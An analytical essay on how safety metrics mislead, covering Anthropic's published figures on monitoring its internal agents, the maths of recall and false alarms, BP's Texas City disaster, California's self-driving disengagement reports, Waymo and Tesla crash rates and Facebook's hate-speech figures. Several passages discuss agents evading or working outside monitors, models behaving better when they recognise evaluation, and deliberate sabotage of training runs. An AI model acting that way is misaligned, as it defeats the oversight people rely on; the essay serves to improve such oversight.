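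Outcomes become measurable once a system has enough exposure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash counts beside a benchmark for human drivers. For crashes between vehicles at intersections in which an airbag deployed, the benchmark is 155 and Waymo had 8. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the benchmark is 66 and Waymo had 5. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the counts are 7 and 6, and the difference is not statistically significant. Waymo chose the method and did the counting itself, but the comparison uses real crashes, and nobody could have made it in 2016.

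AI companies can accumulate trials much faster than car makers. If software agents made a billion decisions in a month and none was harmful, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three harmful decisions per billion. But the rule works only if somebody knows that every decision was harmless. A harmful decision by a software agent can be easier to miss than a fatal crash, because it may look like any other line in a log.

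### Harm that surfaces late

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company still did not find a January incident until August. An incident count published in the spring would have missed it, even with honest reporters and a clear definition of an incident.

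In other cases the harm is delayed. An agent might write a flaw into the training code for a future model that might hurt nobody until that model is in use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) lists lagging indicators among the reasons that people fail to sense what is happening in a system they are trying to control.

Screening, testing and spending produce figures straight away. A company can report on Monday how many actions it screened last week, and the count is large enough that chance barely affects it. It is harder to work out what such a figure implies about harm.

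### Anthropic's figures on its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research and development (R&D) AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. It included Anthropic's own figures for each. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company plans to publish the measures regularly, so they may become recurring metrics. Anthropic said it wanted to let outsiders see how fast AI development is moving. It didn't present the figures as a count of harms, but readers may still draw conclusions about safety from the oversight figures.

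Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its R&D work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, where a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A separate offline system reads transcripts afterward. It flags around 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads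 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that it reads 50 to 100 million a week and that people receive roughly one in every one or two million.

During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Kind of measure |
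|---|---|---|
| R&D work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Activity |
| Agent actions screened before they run | 100% on the main internal platform | Activity |
| Agent decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000 | Activity, though it also depends on how the agents behave |
| Cases escalated to people | About 50 a week | Activity |
| R&D computing power spent on safety | 6% (12% for AI-driven R&D) | Input, recorded after the company has used it |

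None of these is an outcome. The block rate comes closest because some blocked decisions would have caused harm, but others may have been harmless and misjudged by the monitor.

According to Business Today, Anthropic considers computing power an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise. It also says that the industry has no standard methods for these measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. Soni reports that Anthropic calls its computing shares conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. On oversight, Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports the company's warning that individual agents rarely misbehave but that the consequences of a single decision could grow as automation increases.

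The 100% figure applies to one platform. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said that the company had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. That leaves an unknown share of use outside this monitoring, and an agent that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to work there.

The number of escalated cases can reflect the review team's capacity rather than the agents' behavior. If a company sends reviewers the 50 most worrying cases each week because that is as many as they can read, the number will stay at 50 even in a week when the agents behave far worse. The safety share of computing power can also change for reasons unrelated to safety work. If a company doubled its capability research and left its safety research unchanged, a share of 6% would fall to about 3%.

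### From blocked decisions to harmful ones

The relation between a block rate and the true rate of harmful decisions depends on how good the monitor is. Write *p* for the share of decisions that are harmful and *r* for the monitor's recall, the share of harmful decisions that it catches. Write *f* for its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless decisions that it blocks. The recorded rate *b* is then

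*b* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The *p* × *r* term covers harmful decisions that the monitor blocks, and (1 − *p*) × *f* covers harmless ones that it blocks by mistake. Anthropic published *b*. To work back to *p*, a reader also needs *r* and *f*:

*p* = (*b* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If there are no false alarms, so that *f* is zero, a rate of one in 47,000 means about 21,300 harmful decisions blocked per billion. The number of harmful decisions that got through then depends only on recall.

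| Assumed recall | Harmful decisions per billion | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23,600 | 21,300 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 42,600 | 21,300 | 21,300 |
| 10% | 213,000 | 21,300 | 191,000 |

The published figure would be identical in all three cases, although the number of missed decisions differs by a factor of about 80.

Small changes in the false alarm rate matter just as much, because nearly all decisions are harmless. If the monitor wrongly blocked one in 50,000 harmless decisions, about 20,000 of the 21,300 blocks would be mistakes and about 1,300 would be correct. At one in 47,000, every block could be a mistake. The same published rate could come from agents that almost never misbehave and a monitor that occasionally blocks harmless decisions, or from agents that misbehave often and a monitor that misses most of it.

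Publishing the block rate regularly doesn't remove this ambiguity. If engineers improved the monitor's recall from 40% to 80%, the block rate would double with no change in the agents' behavior, and a reader might conclude that the agents had become more dangerous. If newer models got better at evading the monitor, the metric could drift from real outcomes, with the block rate falling while harmful decisions became more common.

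The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. With *r* and *f* both at zero, *b* is zero whatever *p* is, so a chart of blocked requests on those platforms would have shown no problems. The case shows why a low count of blocks is uninformative on its own, but it is not evidence that the agent monitor, which is a different system, has poor recall.

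A company can raise recall by setting its monitor to block or flag more, but this also raises false alarms. At a billion decisions a month, one extra false alarm per 100,000 harmless decisions adds 10,000 cases a month. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare the problem with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. An overloaded reviewer may dismiss a real attack, so a more sensitive detector may not prevent more harm.

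For a system with several stages, recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If a first monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts, an automated second review keeps 80% of those, and people act on 70% of the ones that reach them, the whole system stops about 50%. Publishing only the first monitor's 90% would make the system seem far more effective than it is.

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, a research institute that studies how to govern AI, asks companies to publish most of the missing numbers. These include the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the time between an attack and its detection, and how many synthetic attacks (test cases the company plants itself) reach human review and later stages. The paper also explains why some reassuring figures have little value. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript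 that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, a monitor could flag all of those and still miss every subtle one.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, likewise treat "monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts" and "monitors would detect a rogue deployment" as separate claims that each need evidence. Anthropic does test its offline monitoring, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on those evaluations and another on the monitoring's limitations. The evidence a reader needs is therefore partly in other documents, and a block rate that circulates in the news without it is easy to misread.

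The rule of three can also be applied to decisions that the monitor allowed. If reviewers found nothing harmful in a random sample of about 16,000 of them, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, the case of 10% recall and no false alarms, in which 191,000 harmful decisions per billion got through. Lowering the bound to the 2,400 per billion missed at 90% recall would take a sample of about 1.3 million with no harmful decisions in it. The method also depends on reviewers recognising a harmful decision when they read one, which may be difficult if the harm comes from the combination of dozens of steps that each look innocent.

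### Texas City

Evaluators sometimes avoid activity measures by counting a common harm in place of a rare one, as the oil company BP did at its American refineries. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

In January 2007, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Those rates tracked injuries from causes such as falls and vehicle accidents, while process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself.

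The injury rate measured outcomes, since each event it counted was a harm to somebody. But falls and explosions have largely different causes. Better handrails and footwear can bring the injury rate down year after year without fixing a faulty level gauge or a badly designed vent. Injuries also happen often enough for managers to get a new figure every month, whereas a refinery can run for decades without a major explosion, so managers focused on the more common harm.

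An AI company could make the same mistake with a count of blocked actions. Most of those actions might be clumsy errors, such as an agent trying to delete the wrong folder. If the company trained its models to avoid those errors, the block rate might halve without changing the chance that an agent would deliberately sabotage a training run. Anthropic's warning about growing consequences points to a related problem, because harm can rise even as the rate of misbehaviour falls if each lapse does more damage.

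The Baker panel recommended that BP use both leading and lagging indicators specific to process safety. Some useful indicators of this type are activity measures, such as the number of overdue inspections on pressure equipment. Explosions are too rare for BP to have relied on counting them, so many of its measures of explosion risk had to record what people at the plant did.

### The case for activity measures

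When harm is rare, counts of harm over short periods are mostly luck. Suppose one company can expect a serious incident every two years on average, and another every ten. If incidents happen independently, the first has a 61% chance of getting through a year without one, and the second has a 90% chance. Both will report zero in 55% of years. A regulator who judged them by outcomes alone usually couldn't tell them apart, and would often learn which was more dangerous only after someone had been hurt. If the more dangerous company screened half of its agents' actions and the safer one screened all of them, the regulator could see that difference in the first month.

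Outsiders can also check many activity measures more easily than a claim about risk. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. The number of chips is known and companies can log their use, but nobody can inspect a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor these metrics.

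Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and publish how they divide their computing power. They argue that companies under pressure would look for loopholes, so a basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown in AI development, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Somebody also has to decide which research counts as capability work. An auditor can confirm how many chips a company used for a project much more easily than whether the project was about safety.

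Activity measures also track things a company controls. A safety manager can act on learning that 8% of agent traffic bypasses the monitor, but not on learning that there were no disasters this quarter. For the same reason, it is fairer to require a company to screen every action than to require it to have no disasters, which depends partly on luck. However, a company can improve an activity measure without reducing harm, for example by screening every action with a monitor that almost never blocks anything.

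Low values of an activity measure are often more informative than high ones. If a monitor covers 60% of agent actions, and the rest are just as likely to be harmful, the company can't be catching more than 60% of harmful actions in real time, however good the monitor is. At 100% coverage, the monitor could still catch anywhere from none to all of them, so coverage is better for finding failures than for demonstrating success. For the contractor platforms, a coverage figure for each type of traffic would have shown 0% and revealed the problem immediately, which a count of blocked requests could not have done.

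Activity measures are therefore reasonable evidence that a company has taken a necessary precaution, but the company needs further evidence to show that the precaution reduces harm. A figure such as "100% screened" is much more useful to a reader who knows roughly how often the screening works.

### Combining imperfect metrics

Evaluators can get some of that further evidence by reading several metrics together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI study, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and whether oversight is keeping up. They accept that no single metric correlates perfectly with either, but argue that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses.

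Chan and colleagues focus on the gap between how much oversight a company's R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can raise the need, because faster research produces more code and experiments to check. AI tools can help with the checking, but a company may also cut the number of researchers who understand the work. They separate the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually carried out, since a company with good tools and plenty of experts may not use them, because of cost or negligence. Anthropic's figure of 100% screened measures the oversight that takes place, but not how much the agents' work requires.

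Several of the 14 metrics have gaps that others partly fill.

| Metric | What it leaves out | A metric that helps |
|---|---|---|
| How computing power is divided among R&D activities | Safety work that depends mainly on people | How researchers divide their time |
| Share of deliberate subversion attempts that oversight catches in experiments | Whether models would try subversion unprompted | Tests for misaligned behaviour |
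| Number and severity of real subversion incidents | Incidents that nobody detects | The share caught in experiments |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether the AI's work is any good | Share of AI-generated work with defects |

The incident count and the detection experiments together help solve the recorded-rate formula. If false alarms are negligible, the true rate *p* is the recorded rate *b* divided by *r*, the share of attempts that oversight catches. Suppose the recorded rate of subversion attempts doubles over a year. If experiments show that oversight caught 40% of planted attempts at the start of the year and 80% at the end, the true rate probably hasn't changed. If it caught 40% both times, the true rate has probably doubled. Telling these cases apart requires both metrics. This reasoning assumes that planted attempts are about as hard to catch as real ones, but models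 instructed to misbehave may do it less subtly than models acting on their own.

The defect metric is close to an outcome. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the share of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, with separate figures for each level of human oversight. In an invented example, 4% of lightly reviewed changes have defects and 1% of fully reviewed ones do. If lightly reviewed work grows from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall defect rate rises from 1.6% to 2.8%, although the AI is no worse at its job. Someone who saw only the overall rate could conclude that the model had deteriorated, when the company had in fact reduced its checking. Chan and colleagues would see a rise in defects together with more use of AI in high-stakes decisions as a serious warning.

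Metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses only if they don't share them. The detection experiments and the tests for misaligned behaviour both take place in artificial settings, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. If models behave better in all such tests, a company could run twenty of them and get reassuring results that all share the same error. Adding a measure from real work, such as the defect rate, would be more informative than adding another such test.

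The more revealing metrics also tend to take more effort to collect. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies that want to know how automation affects oversight start with surveys of AI use in high-stakes decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. Counting subversion incidents takes somewhat more effort, and tracking defects takes the most, because someone has to tag each piece of AI-generated work and follow it until its faults appear. Some of the figures may also be too commercially sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents and the division of computing power to governments in confidence, with the public perhaps seeing totals for the whole industry.

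## How counting rules and detection shape the number

Any count of events depends on the rule for which events qualify and on whether somebody notices them. If either changes, the published number can rise or fall while the system stays as safe as before. Anthropic's figures on its agents cover too short a period to show this. The effects of counting rules are easier to see in California's reports on self-driving cars, which were published for more than a decade, and in Facebook's figures on hate speech, which began in 2018.

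### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report "disengagements." The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as deactivations of autonomous mode that occurred because the technology detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For each disengagement, companies reported the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a plain-language account of the cause. They also reported how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode each month.

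The rule didn't require anyone to calculate a rate, but journalists, analysts and the companies themselves usually did:

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles / reported disengagements.

Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released another set of figures in February 2026. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, picked out three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

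| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

At face value, the figures imply that Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's and 94 times as good as Nuro's. Luck probably doesn't explain the gaps. With only 20 events, Zoox's long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per event, but even the low end is well above Waymo's figure. The rate can't show whether Zoox had better software, drove on easier roads, employed less cautious test drivers or counted fewer takeovers as reportable.

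The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports as an example of the wider mistake of treating data collected for monitoring or compliance as a comparative test. Such data can be accurate and still not support the comparison.

### How the number moved without the cars getting safer

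Apple's reports show how much the choice of what to count can matter. From April 2017 to June 2018, its test cars drove 24,604 miles and recorded 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or about one event every third of a mile. In July 2018 Apple began reporting only "important disengagements". Its definition, as quoted by Consumer Watchdog, covered situations that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Apple reported 28 of these over the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

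Apple's software may well have improved that summer, but not by a factor of 6,000. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives a less extreme starting point of 1.1 miles per disengagement, apparently by pooling the two periods. The new definition was arguably closer to the law, which covered only failures and cases where the driver had to take over for safety. That definition also left Apple to decide what might have happened if the driver had done nothing.

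Every company had to decide which disengagements to report. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. If there had been 5,000 in total and Waymo had reported them all, the rate would have been one every 127 miles.

Waymo judged which takeovers mattered for safety by replaying them in a simulator that its own engineers had built. The simulator predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done if the driver had not intervened. This is a sensible way to investigate a near miss, but any count based on the results depends on the simulator's accuracy. If it wrongly predicted that a cyclist would swerve out of the way, Waymo could have classed a takeover that prevented a collision as routine.

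Waymo's rate fell by 75% in 2016, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per thousand miles. Almost all of the fall came from failures that the software detected in itself, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07. Takeovers that drivers made for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo chose the thresholds at which the software handed over control, and described them as conservative. Looser thresholds would have lowered the rate, but so would more reliable equipment, and nothing in Waymo's report suggests that it loosened the thresholds that year. A reader who saw only the overall rate couldn't have told which had happened.

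The California DMV has described its disengagement reporting rule in two different ways. Waymo's filing quotes the department's original explanation that the definition would keep manufacturers from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". The DMV's 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* described the same rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the later description would have reported far more disengagements than one that followed the original.

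The choice of roads also affected the disengagement rate. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, complained that companies limited disengagements by choosing their demonstration routes carefully and avoiding urban areas with cyclists and pedestrians, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Cruise tested in central San Francisco, so he had an interest in saying this, but he was right that route choice can lower the count. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 1,000 miles in the city and one every 10,000 miles on freeways. Over 100,000 miles split equally between the two, it has 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If 90% of those miles are on freeways instead, it has 19, or one every 5,263 miles.

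Careful test drivers make a car look worse because they take over more often. Waymo trained its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety, and Apple's had to take over before the car reached a situation beyond its abilities, such as a construction zone. Vogt said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists. A company could have improved its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would have made its tests more dangerous for everyone nearby.

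Companies didn't have to report disengagements from cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. As a company's most reliable driving moved into commercial service, its reports covered only the driving it was still testing. For example, a company that drove a million miles on familiar streets with 10 disengagements, and 100,000 miles in a new city with 50, would report about one disengagement every 18,000 miles. If it opened a commercial service on the familiar streets the next year and nothing else changed, it would report one every 2,000 miles.

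Something similar may have happened to Waymo. Its miles per disengagement rose from 1,244 in 2015 to 5,128 in 2016 and 11,017 in 2018. Waymo (2019) publicised the 2018 figure as a 50% reduction in its disengagement rate within a year. Crowe (2021) reported 29,945 miles for 2020 in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. In 2025 the figure was 19,234, about a third lower, although Waymo had by then expanded its driverless taxi service to several cities. The drop seems more likely to come from a change in the driving that Waymo was still testing than from worse software, but nobody can confirm that from the rate.

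The reports also left out tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit to Test Its* (2026). It therefore had no disengagement rate, while many thousands of its customers used its driver-assistance software on the same roads.

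### Why California dropped the metric

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026, replacing disengagement reporting. In its statement of reasons, the DMV said the metric "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on actual performance problems, whereas disengagement data also reflected companies' operational decisions and cautious safety practices.

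The companies had pushed for the change. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that stakeholders wanted to report system failures instead, so that they would not have to report large numbers of routine deactivations. According to the final statement, the industry was also united against expanding disengagement reporting. Apple's two figures alone are strong evidence for the companies' criticism, but the companies' interest in the change is a good reason to examine the replacement closely.

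The old reports were still somewhat useful for tracking one company over time. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The drop might reflect harder routes or more cautious drivers, but a regulator would have good reason to ask the company what caused it.

Waymo's descriptions of individual disengagements were probably more useful to engineers and regulators than its 2016 rate of one per 5,128 miles. Of the 124 disengagements that year, Waymo attributed 51 to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted manoeuvres by the car and 20 to errors of perception. It attributed one to weather.

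### Do the replacements escape the same faults?

Under the new rules, companies report several numbers instead of one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, along with wider collision reporting.

| New metric | How an event comes to count | How the number can still mislead |
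|---|---|---|
| System failures that affect driving | The company decides that a takeover responded to a malfunction | Confident mistakes may not count as malfunctions |
| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car gets stuck | A car that presses on when unsure avoids being counted |
| Hard braking | The car's deceleration crosses a fixed threshold | Some hard braking prevents crashes |
| Collisions | The crash meets federal reporting criteria | Companies differ in how many crashes they find out about |
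| Miles travelled | The company records the distance | An easy mile counts as much as a difficult one |

The closest successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", the rules' term for a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During testing, companies report one only if the test driver took over in response to it. This excludes courtesy takeovers and most precautionary ones, which removes much of the noise that cautious drivers added to disengagement counts.

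However, someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. When one of Waymo's cars made an unwanted manoeuvre in 2016, its sensors and computers may all have been working as designed. One company might treat the manoeuvre as a failure to drive reliably, while another might argue in good faith that nothing had broken. Drivers' safety takeovers made up about two thirds of Waymo's reportable total that year. If companies interpret the new term "malfunction" narrowly, they will leave out many such events, including cases in which the software made a serious error and did not detect it.

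Immobilised vehicles are harder to hide because people can see a car blocking a junction. The DMV collects counts of them for both driverless testing and commercial service, which fills part of the gap that deployment left in the old reports. But the count covers only one kind of failure. An engineer could lower it by programming cars to continue when unsure, which might be an improvement or a serious danger.

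The DMV's February announcement proposed a precise definition of hard braking. The car must be on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, lose at least 3 metres per second of speed, and decelerate at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Just above that deceleration limit, which is roughly half the acceleration of gravity, losing enough speed takes about 0.6 seconds. Unlike with disengagements, two companies that apply this rule to the same recording should get the same answer.

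Even with a precise definition, hard braking still isn't a measure of danger. The count includes a car that correctly brakes hard for a child who has run into the road, but omits one that hits the child without braking, which would be counted as a collision instead. The speed limit condition also excludes many residential streets, where children are more likely to be. Because of the work involved, the DMV dropped an earlier plan to make companies explain what contributed to each braking event and how they had fixed it. It can still ask about particular cases, but the routine data will not show whether the braking was appropriate.

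Collisions are much closer to the harm people care about. Lin and colleagues describe the limits of the data collected under the federal government's crash-reporting order, which the DMV follows. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe one crash, and companies differ in how much they can learn about crashes involving their vehicles. The federal data also lacks miles driven, so calculating a crash rate requires another source.

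The new mileage reports may therefore be the biggest improvement. They cover both testing and commercial service, so a company's safest miles no longer drop out of the data when it starts carrying paying customers. But a company can still improve its rates by choosing easier roads, unless the DMV also knows how those miles divide between freeways, city streets and quiet suburbs.

The state will also receive some evidence that companies don't produce. From July 2026, police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The number of notices will partly reflect where officers patrol and how readily they issue them. But different factors affect a company's own reports, so a company deserves attention if its self-reported figures improve while its notices accumulate.

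### Waymo's crash rates and Tesla's

Tesla and Waymo both publish crash figures that compare their technology favourably with human driving. Waymo's comparison is much stronger, mainly because of the miles it uses to calculate its crash rate and the drivers it compares itself with.

In a study that Lin and colleagues discuss, Kusano and colleagues examined 7.14 million "rider-only" miles, which Waymo's cars drove with no human at the wheel. Police-reported crashes occurred about 2.1 times per million miles, less than half the benchmark rate for human drivers. No test driver could have stepped in to prevent a crash, so nobody had to guess what the car would have done alone, as they did for the disengagement reports.

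Differences in crash detection can also distort comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo's cars carry sensors that record even minor contacts, whereas statistics on human drivers mostly come from police reports. The federal road-safety agency estimates that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and the police record two of them. A robotaxi with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would look 25% worse than human drivers in police data, even though it was actually 17% better. Researchers can correct for unreported crashes, but they have to estimate how many there are.

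The main objection to Waymo's figures is that the company holds the detailed data and helps build the benchmark. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates the results, since only an operator has such complete records of its own mileage. They ask for transparent methods and, where possible, independent replication. They also stress that the results apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

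Tesla has published a quarterly Vehicle Safety Report since 2018. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver assistance in use. The figure was 1.29 million miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot and about 670,000 for American vehicles in general. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was active within five seconds before impact, so drivers or software can't remove a crash from the count by switching Autopilot off at the last moment.

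Teslas using Autopilot have a reported crash rate less than a tenth of the national average, but something other than Autopilot must explain part of the gap, because Teslas driven without it also did nearly twice as well as the average. Teslas are newer than most cars, and their owners are not typical drivers. The two figures also count different crashes. Tesla counts those severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure comes from police-reported crashes, many of which set off no airbag.

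Critics most often object that drivers use Autopilot mainly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose drivers crash once every 2 million miles on freeways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, Autopilot will have one crash every 1.54 million miles. If 30% of general driving is on freeways, the general figure will be one every 645,000. The difference in road type alone would make Autopilot appear 2.4 times safer.

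| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles with no human driver | Miles with a human supervising Autopilot |
| Comparison | Benchmarks built for human drivers in similar conditions | Teslas without Autopilot in use, and all American driving |
| Main objection | The company controls the data and helps build the benchmark | Autopilot miles are mostly on safer roads |

Tesla's figure reflects how safely a person and the software drive together, so even a perfect adjustment for roads wouldn't show how well the software drives alone. If an attentive driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the miles count as safe Autopilot miles. The figure could stay excellent even if drivers were constantly correcting dangerous mistakes.

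### Facebook's proactive rate

Harmful posts are harder for a company to count than car crashes, because most leave no physical evidence. In the second quarter of 2021, Facebook reported removing 31.5 million pieces of hate speech, with a "proactive rate" of 97.6%. This rate is the share of removed posts that Facebook found before any user reported them. It was about 24% in late 2017, so Facebook could point to a large improvement.

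That October, the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed. In one document, staff estimated that the company might be acting on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. The Journal described the estimate as a share of views, meaning that the posts Facebook's automated systems removed accounted for 3–5% of the times people saw hate speech. The estimate seemed to contradict the proactive rate, and many readers concluded that one of the two must be false.

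Both can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break the rules. Facebook removes 50, of which its software found 48 first and users reported two. The proactive rate is 48/50, or 96%, and the removal rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. More generally, if software finds *A* of the removed posts first, users report the other *U*, and there are *V* violating posts in all, then

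proactive rate = *A* / (*A* + *U*)

removal rate = (*A* + *U*) / *V*.

The first formula doesn't include the total number of violating posts, *V*. The proactive rate would still have been 96% if 95 or 95,000 violating posts had stayed up instead of 950. In the terms used earlier for Anthropic's monitor, the proactive rate doesn't measure recall.

The proactive rate can even move in the opposite direction from the company's performance.

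| What the company does | Found first by software | Removed after users' reports | Proactive rate | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 | 2 | 96% | 5% |
| Ignores users' reports | 48 | 0 | 100% | 4.8% |
| Handles users' reports far better | 48 | 52 | 48% | 10% |

A company's score would fall by half if it doubled its removals by acting on user reports, and would be perfect if it stopped acting on them.

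The metric is still useful for tracking how much Facebook relies on users' reports. If it relied on them entirely, it would remove a hateful post only after someone had seen and reported it, and members of small private groups devoted to hatred rarely report one another. A rise from 24% to 97% is good evidence that software was finding a much larger share of the hate speech Facebook removed, but it doesn't show how much remained.

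Facebook didn't deny that its systems removed a small share of the posts that broke its rules. A spokesman told the Journal that the percentages covered posts removed using AI and left out other measures, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, argued publicly that it was a mistake to focus only on removals. Facebook's software removes a post only when it rates the post likely enough to break the rules, because with a lower threshold it would delete more posts that don't. Rosen said the most important number was prevalence, or how much hate speech people actually see.

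To estimate prevalence, Facebook samples content views on its platform and has reviewers check whether the content broke the rules. Rosen put the figure for hate speech at about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, down by almost half over three quarters. Violating posts count in proportion to how often they are viewed. The sample includes posts that neither the software nor any user had flagged, so prevalence doesn't depend on recall in the way the proactive rate does.

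Estimating how often people view hate speech takes a large sample because such views are rare. If reviewers checked 10,000 views at random and found five containing hate speech, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 per 10,000. Facebook couldn't have detected the rate falling by half with a sample that small. With a million views and 500 containing hate speech, the range would narrow to about 4.6 to 5.5 per 10,000.

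Prevalence also has weaknesses. It depends on Facebook's definition of hate speech and on reviewers who understand the language and the local insults. It can fall because people watch more harmless videos, even if they see as much hate speech as before. An average across the whole platform also hides concentrations. If 1% of users saw all the hate speech and viewed as much content as the average user, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean that about one in 20 things they viewed was hateful.

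Prevalence was still a better guide than the proactive rate to how well Facebook caught hate speech. Facebook published both, but most readers thought the proactive rate of "97%" was the share of hate speech that Facebook caught.

An AI developer could report that, of the accounts it banned for misuse, its own systems found 97% before anyone complained. That could be true whether the developer caught nearly all misuse or hardly any. To tell which, it would need to estimate how common misuse is among all accounts, including those nobody had flagged.

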